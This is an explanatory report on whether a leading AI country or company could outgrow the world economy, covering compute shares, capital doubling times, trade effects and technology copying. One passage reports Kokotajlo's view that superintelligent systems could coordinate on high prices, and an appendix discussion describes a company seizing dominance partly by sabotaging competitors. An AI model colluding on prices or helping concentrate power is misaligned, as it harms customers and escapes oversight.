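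### Who has the computing power

A country's share of the world's AI chips is a rough measure of how much AI it could run. Published estimates of this share differ because they are based on counts of different things.

Most national figures count computing power by where the chips are located. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of linked AI chips), and China had 15%. The Council of Economic Advisers, which uses the same data, gives the American share as 74%, but notes that the data cover only 10 to 20% of the world total. The estimate is also becoming outdated, because world AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. If that pace has continued, companies have installed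 about four-fifths of today's capacity since May 2025.

A white paper from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, cited in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025), puts China ahead, with 39% of the world's "intelligent computing" capacity to the United States' 31%. Epoch AI's figures cover known clusters of AI chips, so part of the difference between the two counts probably comes from what each includes. But the difference is too large to be rounding, and it matters to any argument that relies on the American lead.

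Ownership is a separate matter from location, since a data centre in Norway may belong to an American company. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) covers chips owned by the largest American cloud companies, the AI developer xAI and Chinese customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a handful of very large cloud companies own most of the world's AI computing power. These companies are usually listed as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, sometimes with Oracle. All are American, so American companies own more than half of it.

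Owners also rent chips to one another and to outside customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the companies building the most advanced models probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's use is growing faster than the total. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, with data to August 2026, counts only the computing power used to train notable models and groups it by the developer's country. The United States and China together account for nearly all of it.

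By any of these measures, AI chips are a tiny part of the world's capital. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's AI chips are equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026), which estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, prices an eight-chip server at about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. If each of those chips is equivalent to one H100, all the world's AI computing power would cost about $0.9 trillion to build, or roughly 0.2% of Davidson's estimate of the world's physical capital.

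Even if AI were as capable as people, today's chips could replace about 280 million workers, far fewer than the world employs. This assumes that one server could do the work of over a hundred workers, as *Part 1* estimates. The figure is very rough because it relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power whose plausible range spans a factor of 10,000.

### How many doublings a leader needs

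An appendix to the Forethought essay considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get a temporary lead by automating AI research first, then protect it by buying most AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging competitors. By then, AI would do far more thinking than humans, so the company would control nearly all of the world's thinking. It would still have to acquire more than half of the world's physical capital before a rival caught up.

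A leader in AI would have to use its capital to build more capital, because it could not buy a majority of the world's stock. Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion a year and physical capital at four times that, or $400 trillion. A company that spent $1 trillion a year on physical capital, more than the American government does, would acquire only 0.25% of that stock each year.

Davidson generously assumes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months before it loses its advantage in AI. Nine doublings would turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion, so the capital would have to double every month. If it doubled yearly, the company would have about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Even monthly doubling may not be enough, because world output in 2026 is closer to $128 trillion, and four times that is also $512 trillion. Davidson thinks a company is unlikely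 to succeed but finds the possibility surprisingly plausible. A company has the advantage of being better coordinated than a country, and could more easily refuse sales that help its rivals.

A country with a quarter of the world's capital has a much easier task. It has to triple its capital relative to everyone else's, which means doubling it about 1.6 more times than the rest of the world doubles theirs. The table gives the doubling time each contender would need to overtake the rest of the world's combined capital before its lead ran out, assuming nobody else's capital grew.

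| Starting capital | Doublings needed | With a 6-month lead | With a 9-month lead | With a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the world's | 1.6 | 3.8 months | 5.7 months | 15 months |
| Half a percent of the world's | 7.6 | 24 days | 36 days | 3.1 months |
| $1 trillion against $400 trillion | 8.6 | 21 days | 32 days | 2.8 months |

The country with a quarter of the world's capital may be China. Qian and Liu use figures that put China's capital stock at $99.6 trillion in 2019 and the American stock at $69.1 trillion. Measured against Davidson's rough world total, these are about 25% and 17%, and the United States would need 2.3 doublings instead of 1.6. China also installs about 52% of the world's new industrial robots each year. A country could therefore lose the race to AGI and still win the race to build industry, a possibility that Davidson and the philosopher William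 MacAskill take up in a 2026 podcast, Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*

Qian and Liu simulated the American and Chinese economies over 20 years. In one version, AI systems ("agents") produce output on their own. China starts with 149.5 million agents and adds 5 million a year, while the United States starts with 44.5 million and adds about 1.5 million. The starting numbers are based on how many people use generative AI at work. AI gets 15% of each country's capital, and mature AI uses its share 20% more efficiently. American output stays higher throughout, but China's rises more steeply. They conclude that China might overtake the United States if it keeps adding agents faster and closes the gap in AI quality.

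The simulation can't show whether either country would outgrow the world. It holds the capital stock fixed and adds agents on a preset schedule, so higher output never pays for more machines.

### How fast capital could double

Davidson estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI. This estimate comes from his work with Rose Hadshar on an "industrial explosion", in which automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. Binder (2026) reaches a similar figure by a more detailed method in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*.

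Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, calculated how quickly the US economy could produce a copy of itself if it reinvested all its output. He used a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann. His data came from US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from every other, and from companion tables that list the equipment and buildings each industry holds. He assumed full automation but no other new technology.

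In the earlier example of machines that build machines, $3 trillion of capital produces $1 trillion a year, and 5% of the capital wears out each year. Reinvesting all the output would give growth of about 28% a year. Binder's automated economy grows much faster because it runs its equipment for longer hours and makes mostly machinery, metals and other goods used to build more capital. Robots add little to the cost, since a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

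| Assumptions | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Factories run at emergency levels, with central estimates of robot and chip costs | about 11 months |
| The same, allowing for construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Half of output goes to consumption | 20 months |
| Robots and computing cost ten times as much, and factories keep today's hours | just over 2 years |

These rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, whereas today's makes too many consumer goods and services and too few machines. Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* models the transition sector by sector. Binder finds that total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. The prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers.

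Binder points out that when production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If all other countries followed the leader's path two years later, a leader that started with 25% of world output would reach 57%. A 19-month lead would bring it to half, and a six-month lead to only 32%. These shares apply once the leader has grown at full speed for the whole of its lead. If production took four years to double during the transition, even a two-year head start would at first give a share of only about 32%.

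The calculation shows what machines could do, but not whether anyone will build and run them this way. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence about how likely it is. Commenters on *Part 1* also doubted that chip factories could double that fast, given their long lead times. Binder replied that chips are a small fraction of the capital an automated economy needs, but acknowledged that he hadn't investigated chip production in detail.

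### When the clock starts

Davidson originally tested the company against how fast capital would double immediately after AGI. In a note he has since added to the essay, he says the measurement should start when the software intelligence explosion ends.

His original reasoning started from the idea that manufacturers get better at making robots by making them. Suppose the rest of the world gets AGI while it still has more capital than the company. The next time the rest of the world doubles its capital, it will build more robots than the company has ever built, learn more from them, and end up with better technology as well as more capital. The company could then never overtake it. This treats the rest of the world as a single producer whose factories all learn from one another, which would overstate how much competing firms and governments share what they learn.

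Davidson came to think that he had given production too much weight. A company with much smarter AI might learn more from each robot it builds. It would keep that advantage until the software explosion slowed and rivals caught up, so what matters is how fast its capital doubles at that point. By then it would have far better AI than when it reached AGI, and would have had more time to experiment with robots. It would also build its capital in many generations, each improving on the last, while the rest of the world built the same amount in one generation.

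How much thinking can make up for a lack of production is a crux here. Davidson suggests a rule in which the growth rate of technology is proportional to

(K^a × C^b)^λ ÷ A^β

K is the physical capital a producer builds, C is its thinking and A is its level of technology. The exponents a and b add up to 1, while λ and β allow for duplicated work and for ideas getting harder to find, as in the earlier research equation. If a and b are both 0.5, a company that builds a 400th as much capital as the rest of the world can learn as fast as the rest of the world by doing 400 times as much thinking. If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2, it needs to do about 26 billion times as much thinking.

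In the scenarios that Davidson now finds most plausible for such a company, it has a six-month lead and about $250 billion of capital, which doubles in a month and then faster and faster. The acceleration is essential because at a constant one-month doubling time, $250 billion becomes only $16 trillion in six months. If the doubling time halves with every three doublings, the company passes $400 trillion in about four months. Davidson still considers this outcome less likely than not.

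### A small country with a six-month lead

Kokotajlo thinks even a small country with a six-month lead could outgrow the rest of the world, if nobody attacked or blockaded it. He assumes the pace of *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote in which AI eventually makes AI research a hundred times faster. If industry sped up as much, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress.

As an example, he imagines that Israel has superintelligent AI and the United States needs six more months to get it. Israel would sell software, drugs, films and consulting abroad, and spend the proceeds on raw materials and labour. It would convert its factories to make cheap, capable robots and use them to build more advanced industry. By the time American companies had comparable AI and were converting their first factories, Israel would be several generations of machinery ahead. It would have more than half of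 the capital that matters for further growth, and could then stop trading with everyone else.

Israel is far from holding the imagined lead today. The Council of Economic Advisers quotes a November 2025 Microsoft report that puts Israel's best AI model 11 months behind the American frontier. Kokotajlo accepts that the United States would catch up fairly quickly if it had more than ten times Israel's computing power.

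Overtaking the rest of the world in capital is harder still. A country with 0.5% of the world's capital would have to double it every 24 days to pass the rest of the world in six months. At Binder's rate of one doubling a year, it would need a lead of more than seven years. Buying capital abroad would help, but raising its share from 0.5% to 5% would cost about $18 trillion, more than a quarter of what the world produces in six months. Even if the purchases took no time, the country would still need to double its capital about every six weeks.

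Kokotajlo answers that superintelligent AI might invent a far faster way to build. He sees a more than 5% but less than 50% chance that it could develop something like self-replicating nanomachines within three months by running experiments in thousands of laboratories at once. Binder makes a more modest case for small countries. He argues that many have enough raw materials for an enormous automated industry, and that a small country with such an industry could field far more firepower than a more populous one without automation.

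Davidson replies that the rest of the world would probably catch up in AI first. The software explosion must end eventually, and other countries would soon have AI about as good as the leader's. If the industrial explosion still had years to run, they could then use their much larger stock of factories to catch up in industry too. Kokotajlo expects the two explosions to overlap, so the leader would already have most of the useful capital by the time other countries caught up in AI.

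Davidson agrees that a country could outgrow the world if it reached that point within six months of the software explosion's end, but he doubts that capital would be doubling in under three months that soon. Doubling every three months would be fast enough for a country that starts with a quarter of the world's capital, since two doublings would take it to 57%. A country that starts with half a percent would reach only 2%. Whether capital could double that fast might therefore decide the outcome for the United States or China, but Israel's capital would have to grow several times faster.

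An AI company could also succeed without its country pulling ahead. Davidson points out that an Israeli AI company would do most of its business with foreign firms, because most firms are outside Israel, and much of the new industry would be in those firms' countries. Israel would pull ahead only if its government and the company worked together to build at home, as Kokotajlo imagines, or if the company outgrew the rest of the world on its own. Established manufacturers, especially those with a near-monopoly on some step of chip production, could also hold out for a large share of the profits, because they could wait six months and deal with the second-place AI company instead.

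Davidson thinks very fast doubling is more plausible if the software explosion comes later, because robotics will have had more time to improve.

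## How trade shares out the leader's gains

Trade affects the leader's share of world output in two ways. It lets other countries grow together as one economy, which may be larger than the leader's. It also sets the prices of the leader's goods, which fall if the leader makes far more of them than before.

### The larger bloc grows faster

In Davidson's closed-economy model, a country can use only its own labour, machines and inventions, but countries that trade extensively can also use one another's. In the Forethought essay, Davidson therefore replaces countries with trading blocs, which are groups of countries that trade freely with one another and restrict trade with outsiders. In this version of the model, larger blocs grow faster than smaller ones.

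Suppose the United States produces 25 units of output, the rest of the world produces 75, and the feedback strength is 1, so that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If all countries trade with each other, the world is a single economy of 100, growing at, say, 4% a year. If the United States stops trading and the other countries continue to trade among themselves, they initially grow at 3% and the United States at 1%.

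| Year | United States | Everyone else | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 10 | 28 | 107 | 21% |
| 20 | 31 | 188 | 14% |
| 30 | 36 | 750 | 5% |
| 33 | 37 | 7,500 | 0.5% |

If every country were closed to trade, the United States would pull away from the rest because it has the largest single economy. Trade among the other countries is enough to reverse that result.

Because the larger side grows faster, a country can outgrow a united rest of the world only if it starts with more than half of world output. This is Davidson's 50% threshold.

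However, starting with just over half of world output is not much of an advantage. With a feedback strength of 1, a country that starts with 60% of world output reaches 90% once its own output has grown 16-fold, while a country that starts with 51% needs its output to grow 196-fold. With a feedback strength of only 0.25, the country that starts with 51% would need its output to grow about 28 million-fold, and it would surely run into physical limits first.

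Davidson's example assumes that all countries get the new AI technology at the same time. A leader that gets it first could pass 50% of world output before the others start to accelerate, which is how Davidson thinks the United States or China might do so. The example also assumes that the countries producing the other 75% stay united. If they split into three closed blocs of 25% each, the United States would grow as fast as each of them, and if they split further, it would grow faster than any of them. But each country has a strong reason to stay in the larger group, because it would grow faster there.

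### Bargaining on either side of half

Few countries would choose to stop trading altogether, since everyone would lose by it. But what each side could achieve without a deal affects the terms it can demand. A country with more than half of world output could stop trading and still outgrow the others, so Davidson argues that it could insist on terms that preserve its path to dominance. (Ending trade would also disrupt supply chains, which weakens the threat.)

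A country with a quarter of world output cannot make such a threat. In a footnote, Davidson considers whether the United States could make deals with other countries one at a time until its share rose above half. He is sceptical, because without trade the American share would shrink towards zero. He adds that a deal that keeps every country's share the same is natural and seems fair, and that trade has not given the United States a majority of world output in the past hundred years.

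Even with a weak fallback, the United States could still raise its share of world output. In the example above, the world would produce 500 after 20 years with free trade, compared with a combined 219 if the two sides stayed separate. If the agreed prices split the extra 281 equally, the United States would end up with 34% of the total, up from 25% originally. Its share would keep rising as growth accelerated but could never pass half, because the other side would receive the same gain on top of a better fallback.

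An equal split of the gains would reduce the share of a leader that already produced most of the world's output, for example from 60% to about 56% after 20 years. A majority therefore helps a country grow faster than the rest of the world only if its government is willing to hold out for better terms.

Most trade deals are between firms, which have different interests from their governments. An American firm that sells robots to a German one charges for the robots, but not for what German industry as a whole learns from them. Davidson argues that a perfectly coordinated United States could charge for that learning too, and that both sides could still gain from the trade while the United States outgrew the rest of the world. He thinks this would require very impressive coordination.

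### The United States and its allies

No country produces half of world output, but a group of allies might. Davidson puts the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, the United Kingdom at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%, for a total of 50.5%.

The margin is so thin that the group would lose its majority if Australia left. Adding other friendly economies, such as South Korea, would widen the margin. But this count uses market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, even all the advanced economies together produce well under half of world output.

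The group may not need a majority, because the remaining countries are unlikely to form a single bloc. *The Shape of the Fractured World in 2025*, a report by the consultancy Capital Economics, finds that China and its geopolitical allies had less than a third of the American bloc's output at the start of 2025. If neutral countries stayed out of both blocs, the American bloc would have a large lead over its main rival. However, the report also finds that China's industrial output alone exceeds that of the United States and its closest allies combined. If growth depends more on factories and robots than on services, the Chinese bloc might lead in the kind of output that matters most for growth.

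Even if the allies outgrew everyone else, one nation would not necessarily produce most of the world's output. The United States accounts for just under half of Davidson's 50.5% figure for the allies. If the allies came to produce 99% of world output and each kept its share of their combined output, the United States would produce about 49% of the world total.

Davidson also considers whether outgrowing the world would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 people out of 100 equally rich ones form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might refuse to start. The danger would be real for the United States, because its allies on Davidson's list together produce 25.5% of world output, slightly more than it does. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, AI might help its members make binding promises,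 or they might accept the risk. A single country would face less risk, because its government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

### What a hundredfold rise in output is worth

A country that makes a hundred times as many robots cannot expect to sell them at the old price. Growth models usually leave out this fall in price because they measure output as a single quantity. How much the price falls depends on how easily buyers switch from other countries' goods to the leader's.

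Suppose each country makes its own distinct goods, and let σ be the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is 2, buyers take 2% more of the leader's goods, relative to other countries', for every 1% fall in their relative price. To sell a hundred times as much, the leader then has to accept a tenth of the old price. Its output is worth ten times as much as before, not a hundred times. In general,

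relative output in value = (relative output in quantity)^(1 − 1/σ)

The table applies this to a leader that starts with 25% of world output and increases the quantity it produces a hundredfold, while everyone else produces the same amount as before. The last two columns show how much more each side can buy, assuming everyone spends their income on the same mix of goods.

| σ | Leader's share of world output | Leader's purchasing power | Everyone else's purchasing power |
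|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3% | falls by 98% | 1.8 times |
| 0.9 | 17% | 1.7 times | 2.9 times |
| 1 | 25% | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 2 | 77% | 33 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 | 91% | 65 times | 2.1 times |
| No limit | 97% | 100 times | unchanged |

If σ is 1, the price falls as fast as the quantity rises, so the leader's share does not change and the whole world shares evenly in the benefits of the leader's hundredfold growth. If σ is below 1, the leader's share falls. With σ at 0.5, the leader even becomes poorer by producing more, which the economist Jagdish Bhagwati called "immiserizing growth" in 1958. A government could avoid this by limiting exports, so the extreme case is unlikely to last.

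The price effect also slows a leader down when σ is well above 1. At constant prices, a leader would have to triple the quantity it produces to go from 25% to 50% of world output. With the price effect, it has to increase that quantity ninefold if σ is 2, and 4.3-fold if σ is 4.

These shares are at current market prices. At the starting year's prices, the leader would produce 97% of the world's output whatever the value of σ. Both measures matter to a country trying to outgrow the rest. Robots are just as useful for building more robots at home after their price falls, but the leader must export more of them to pay for each shipload of imported ore.

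### Prices that keep growth rates together

The price effect can shrink a leader's gains. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) shows that it can also make all countries grow at the same rate in the long run, even if they share no technology.

Acemoglu and Ventura's basic model starts from the earlier economy of machines that build machines, in which a country that invests more grows faster forever. They then add trade between countries. Each country specialises in its own goods and needs some imports to build new capital.

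1. A country that accumulates capital faster than others makes more of its own goods.
2. Its terms of trade, the price of its exports divided by the price of its imports, get worse.
3. Imported parts become more expensive relative to what its machines earn, so the return on new capital falls.
4. Investment slows until the country grows at the same rate as the world.

Meanwhile, the country's demand for imports raises other countries' export prices and encourages them to invest, so part of its growth passes to them.

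To estimate the size of this effect, Acemoglu and Ventura used data on 79 countries from 1965 to 1985. A simple comparison shows no relationship between a country's growth and its terms of trade, but they argue that this comparison mixes two kinds of growth. When a country grows by inventing better products, its export prices hold up, but when it grows by making more of the same products, they should fall. To isolate the second kind, they used the fact that countries that are poor for their levels of schooling and health tend to accumulate capital faster.

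"The World Income Distribution" (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) finds that one extra percentage point of growth from accumulation worsens a country's terms of trade by about 0.6 percentage points a year. This implies a σ of about 2.6, within the range of 2 to 10 that most studies of individual industries find. With that value, the leader in the table above would reach 85% of world output.

The estimate has a standard error of 0.27, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice as large. When Acemoglu and Ventura leave out five oil exporters, the estimate barely changes but is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. They also urge caution. The simple comparison may be more relevant to AI, because an AI leader would probably grow by inventing new products as well as by making more of the old ones.

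Even if countries eventually grow at the same rate, their shares of world output can change before then. Acemoglu and Ventura's formula shows where relative incomes settle when one country can build capital more cheaply than others. If imports make up 30% of the inputs to production, as they assume, and σ is 2.6, a country that started with 25% of world output would end up with half if it could get just 23% more capital from the same inputs. If it could get twice as much, it would end up with about 93%, and only then would its growth slow to the world's rate. The model assumes that each country is small, so the exact numbers are unreliable for a country this large. But they show that the price effect can stop a leader from pulling away forever and still leave it with most of the world's output.

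The basic model also leaves out the advantage of size, which is central to Davidson's argument. Its importance can be roughly compared with that of falling export prices by using home feedback, h, which measures how strongly a country's own output raises its growth rate. In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, a 1% rise in a country's relative output lowers its return on capital by about 0.12% (0.3 ÷ 2.6). When growth is fast, this is almost the same as subtracting 0.12 from h. If h is 0.1, falling export prices would cancel the advantage of size. If h is 0.25, they would remove nearly half of it, and if h is 1, they would hardly matter.

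Other models suggest that trade can increase inequality between countries. Beaudry and Collard (2005) model firms that hesitate to invest because workers can later bargain for part of the return. In their model, opening up to trade widens income gaps between countries by favouring those that already have a lot of capital. They argue that this fits the widening gap in output per worker between countries.

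### AI and the gap between rich and poor countries

In Acemoglu and Ventura's model, falling prices hurt the country that grows fastest, but with AI they could instead hurt its trading partners. *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models a rich and a poor country that differ only in total factor productivity. Both produce goods with labour, ordinary capital and "robots", a broad term for technology that replaces workers. AI makes the robots more productive.

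The World Economic Forum's *Could artificial intelligence widen the gap between rich and poor nations?* (2020) summarises the model and lists three channels through which the gap widens.

- The share of robots in production: Higher productivity makes wages higher in the rich country, so its firms already use more robots. It therefore gains more when robots improve.
- Investment flows: Better robots raise the return on capital most in the rich country. If investors can move their money freely, capital flows there from the poor country, whose GDP falls for a time.
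- Terms of trade: If robots replace only unskilled workers, the goods that such workers make become cheaper. A poor country that exports these goods may suffer a permanent fall in GDP.

Prices move in the AI leader's favour here because robots can make what the poor country sells, whereas Acemoglu and Ventura's leader only makes more of its own specialities. Which effect is stronger depends on what the leader's automated industry produces. The price of the leader's exports falls if it sells large amounts of new kinds of AI services abroad. If it instead uses robots to make clothes and furniture at home, Bangladesh and Vietnam lose more than the leader does.

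Foreign investment could matter more for whether an AI leader outgrows the rest of the world. If the leader offered high returns, it would attract savings from everywhere and could build more than its own savings would pay for. Part of the profits would go to foreign investors, but the factories' output would count toward the leader's GDP.

Still, the divergence that Alonso and colleagues describe would raise the United States' share of world output by only a few percentage points, even at their highest estimate. They also assume that each country's productivity stays fixed apart from the robots, so a country's size never speeds up its growth. Their model explains why poor countries might fall behind, but not why one rich country would pull ahead of the others.

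Poor countries could narrow the gap by adopting AI themselves. But Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper, conclude that low-income countries would probably still gain less growth than advanced ones, even if they were better prepared and had better access to data and technology.

### An economy that makes every kind of good

A leader can avoid lower prices by making new products instead of more of the old ones. If the number of different goods it makes rises by a factor of n, the value of its output rises by a further factor of n^(1/σ). The table uses the same hundredfold rise in quantity, with σ = 2.

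| Rise in the number of different goods | Leader's share of world output |
|---|---|
| None | 77% |
| Tenfold | 91% |
| A hundredfold | 97% |

In the last row, the country makes a hundred times as many kinds of goods but the same amount of each, so no price has to fall and the price effect disappears.

Acemoglu and Ventura considered this possibility and explained why it doesn't happen in their model. Each new product needs a worker to run its production. As a country gets richer, its wages rise, so adding products costs more, and the number it makes stops growing. This reason would no longer hold if AI could do all human work, because a country could build more chips and robots to design and make new products. The cost of adding a product then need not rise with the country's income.

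In a footnote, Acemoglu and Ventura work out what happens if the cost of adding a product rises more slowly than wages. A growing country then adds products, and its terms of trade worsen more slowly. World growth also speeds up and eventually becomes infinite. They rejected this version to keep growth steady, but it is much closer to the future Davidson describes.

A leader could also make the same goods as everyone else. If buyers saw no difference between an American and a German robot, σ would be infinite and the leader's expansion would not worsen its terms of trade. The price of robots would fall for all producers. A leader that made everything would also need fewer imports, and in Acemoglu and Ventura's model the price effect is small for a country that trades little.

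Full automation would therefore weaken the price effect considerably, though perhaps not at once. In the first years after AGI, the leader would mainly have more AI cognitive work to sell, and it would still need other countries' factories. Its terms of trade would be most likely to worsen in those years. That risk would fade as the leader made a wider range of goods, unless it still needed something it could not make.

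### Who gets paid for what stays scarce

As machine thinking becomes abundant, the owners of inputs that stay scarce can charge more for them. In the early years, these inputs could include factories, specialised machines and ores. AI itself might also stay expensive if only one company sold it.

A German factory might pay $60 to use AI systems running in American data centres to design and build a robot worth $100. Ignoring other inputs, $60 of the robot's value then counts towards American GDP and $40 towards Germany's. If competition among AI companies pushes the price of the AI down to $5, Germany's part rises to $95. The same robot can therefore raise either country's share of world output, depending on who has the bargaining power.

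Davidson expects that if there is only one American AI company, it will keep most of the gains from such trade, but that German manufacturers might get most of them if several AI companies compete. In a comment on the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo doubts that the manufacturers would gain this much. He thinks there will be few AI companies, and that superintelligent systems will be clever enough to coordinate on high prices unless regulators force them to compete.

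Kokotajlo also compares the AI leader to Europe in 1500. Most of the world's labour and raw materials were elsewhere, and the European powers competed with one another, but they still captured most of the gains from the trade that followed. The comparison is of limited help because Davidson's question is whether a country could outgrow the world without using force, and Europeans often used force to set the terms of trade. Kokotajlo replies that many of the railways, mines and plantations Europeans built abroad came from peaceful trade, but it is hard to know what terms they would have got without their warships.

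Makers of specialised machines could also bargain hard. Davidson thinks that many steps in chip production have near-monopolies as strong as that of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, but weaker than that of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines. He expects that an AI leader would lose many months if it tried to bypass ASML by going to its suppliers. Such delays do more harm when growth is fast. If a missing machine stopped all growth for six months in an economy that doubles every year, output at every later date would be 29% lower than without the delay. A supplier could charge the leader a large part of the value of that lost output, but only until the leader learned to make the machine itself.

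The owners of ores and other natural resources could keep a share of the gains for longer, because inventions can't create more copper. Suppose a mineral accounts for 1% of the value of world output, its supply is fixed, and the supply of everything else rises a hundredfold. The mineral's owners end up with half of the value of world output if the elasticity of substitution between the mineral and everything else is 0.5, but only 3% if it is 0.8. If the leader lacks such a mineral, much of its gain could therefore go to countries that have it.

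AI would also make minerals less scarce by finding substitutes, improving recycling and reaching deposits that are too expensive to mine today. Each of these would lower mineral prices, and countries that depend on exporting minerals could end up poorer than they are now.

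## Copying, and whether a leader could and would prevent it

A country that can't match the leader's inventions may still be able to copy them. Davidson finds this the most convincing objection to the argument in his Forethought essay, and copying is the part he is least sure about.

### How copying limits a lead

Suppose the leader's technology, A, improves at a constant rate g. The follower invents nothing, but each year it closes a fraction c of the gap between A and its own technology, B:

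speed at which B rises = c × (A − B)

Economists usually trace equations of this kind to Nelson and Phelps (1965), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion and Economic Growth*. Dividing both sides by B gives the follower's growth rate, c × (A/B − 1). When the follower is close behind, it has little left to copy and grows more slowly than the leader. As it falls back it has more to copy and speeds up, until both grow at the rate g. The ratio between them then settles at

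A/B = 1 + g/c

The table gives this ratio for several speeds of invention and copying.

| Gap closed per year (c) | Leader improves 3% a year | 30% | 100% | 300% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 | 7 | 21 | 61 |
| 50% | 1.06 | 1.6 | 3 | 7 |
| 500% | 1.01 | 1.06 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

(A rate of 500% a year means that the follower would halve the gap in about seven weeks if the leader stood still.)

If c stays at 5% while the leader's progress speeds up from 3% to 100% a year, the ratio rises from 1.6 to 21. If copying speeds up by the same factor as invention, the ratio stays at 1.6.

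Suppose the United States starts with 25% of world output and a technology ratio of 1.6, and its output relative to everyone else's rises in proportion to that ratio. A ratio of 21 would then give it 81% of world output. Its share would reach 35% six months after American progress sped up to 100% a year, and would pass half after about 15 months. If c were 26%, the American share would approach half but never exceed it. To approach 90%, the United States would have to hold c down to 2.4%, about half the rate in the first row.

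### Human copiers and machine copiers

Kokotajlo expects copying to stay slow. To copy a new product, engineers elsewhere have to take it apart, work out how to make it and rebuild their own production lines. If those engineers are human, he argues, this takes about as long as it does today, even if the leader is advancing a hundred times faster, so their copy is obsolete by the time they finish. He also thinks that humans couldn't understand many of the products that superintelligent AI would design, and that other products would require manufacturing too delicate for humans to manage. Leaks would also become rarer, because human spies couldn't join the workforce of AI systems that would hold the secrets employees hold now.

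Davidson asks why inventing should speed up more than copying. Someone who copies starts with more clues, such as the product itself, a demonstration or a published paper. He agrees that spying would decline, but thinks it spreads little technology compared with selling and publishing.

Kokotajlo was imagining a leader with superintelligent AI and other countries with nothing comparable for months or years. Davidson assumed that other countries would have capable AI too, either their own or the leader's. Kokotajlo accepts that if Germany, France and Brazil each had a similar AI workforce, copying might speed up almost as much as invention.

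In the equation, a hundredfold speed-up raises the leader's rate of progress from 3% to 300% a year. If the copying rate, c, stays at 5%, as Kokotajlo expects, the ratio is 61. If c also rises a hundredfold, the ratio is 1.6, and if weaker AI speeds up copying only tenfold, the ratio is 7.

That last case is probably the most realistic. Kokotajlo points out that in *AI 2027*, when AI has made AI research a hundred times faster, a project six months behind still can't match the best human researchers. Davidson estimates that a six-month lead at that pace might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He concedes that German firms relying on Chinese AI six months behind the American frontier could well be too slow.

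But German firms might be able to buy American AI instead, depending on how the American industry is organised. If two American developers are about equally advanced, competition could give German firms access to the best systems for a wide range of work, including copying American technology. If one developer makes all the new technology itself, it has a strong reason to refuse to sell to them. If one developer sells AI to other American companies, which then own the inventions, it still gains by selling the same AI to their German imitators, and only the American government would have a reason to stop it.

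### How far behind followers are now

How far followers lag behind the leader is easiest to measure in AI itself. Many of the available figures are for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The leading open models are mostly Chinese. The figures below come from Epoch AI, including a later update in its *Open-weight models*; CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation; and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026).

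| Measured by | Follower | Kind of task | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | General | 4 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five domains | about 8 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

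Epoch AI's four-month lag is the low end of its estimate. For each day from January to late May 2026, it looked for the most recent time when the best model of any kind was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag grows to six months if an open model must score higher to count as having caught up. Even six months may be too short, since open models tend to do worse on tests their developers haven't seen. *How far behind are open models* compares public with private tests and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The newsletter Interconnects criticizes both CAISI and Epoch AI for running models in simple standard setups instead of the coding tools the models trained with.

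AISI found a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models from 2025. On short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI cautions that these results cannot be generalized to other abilities.

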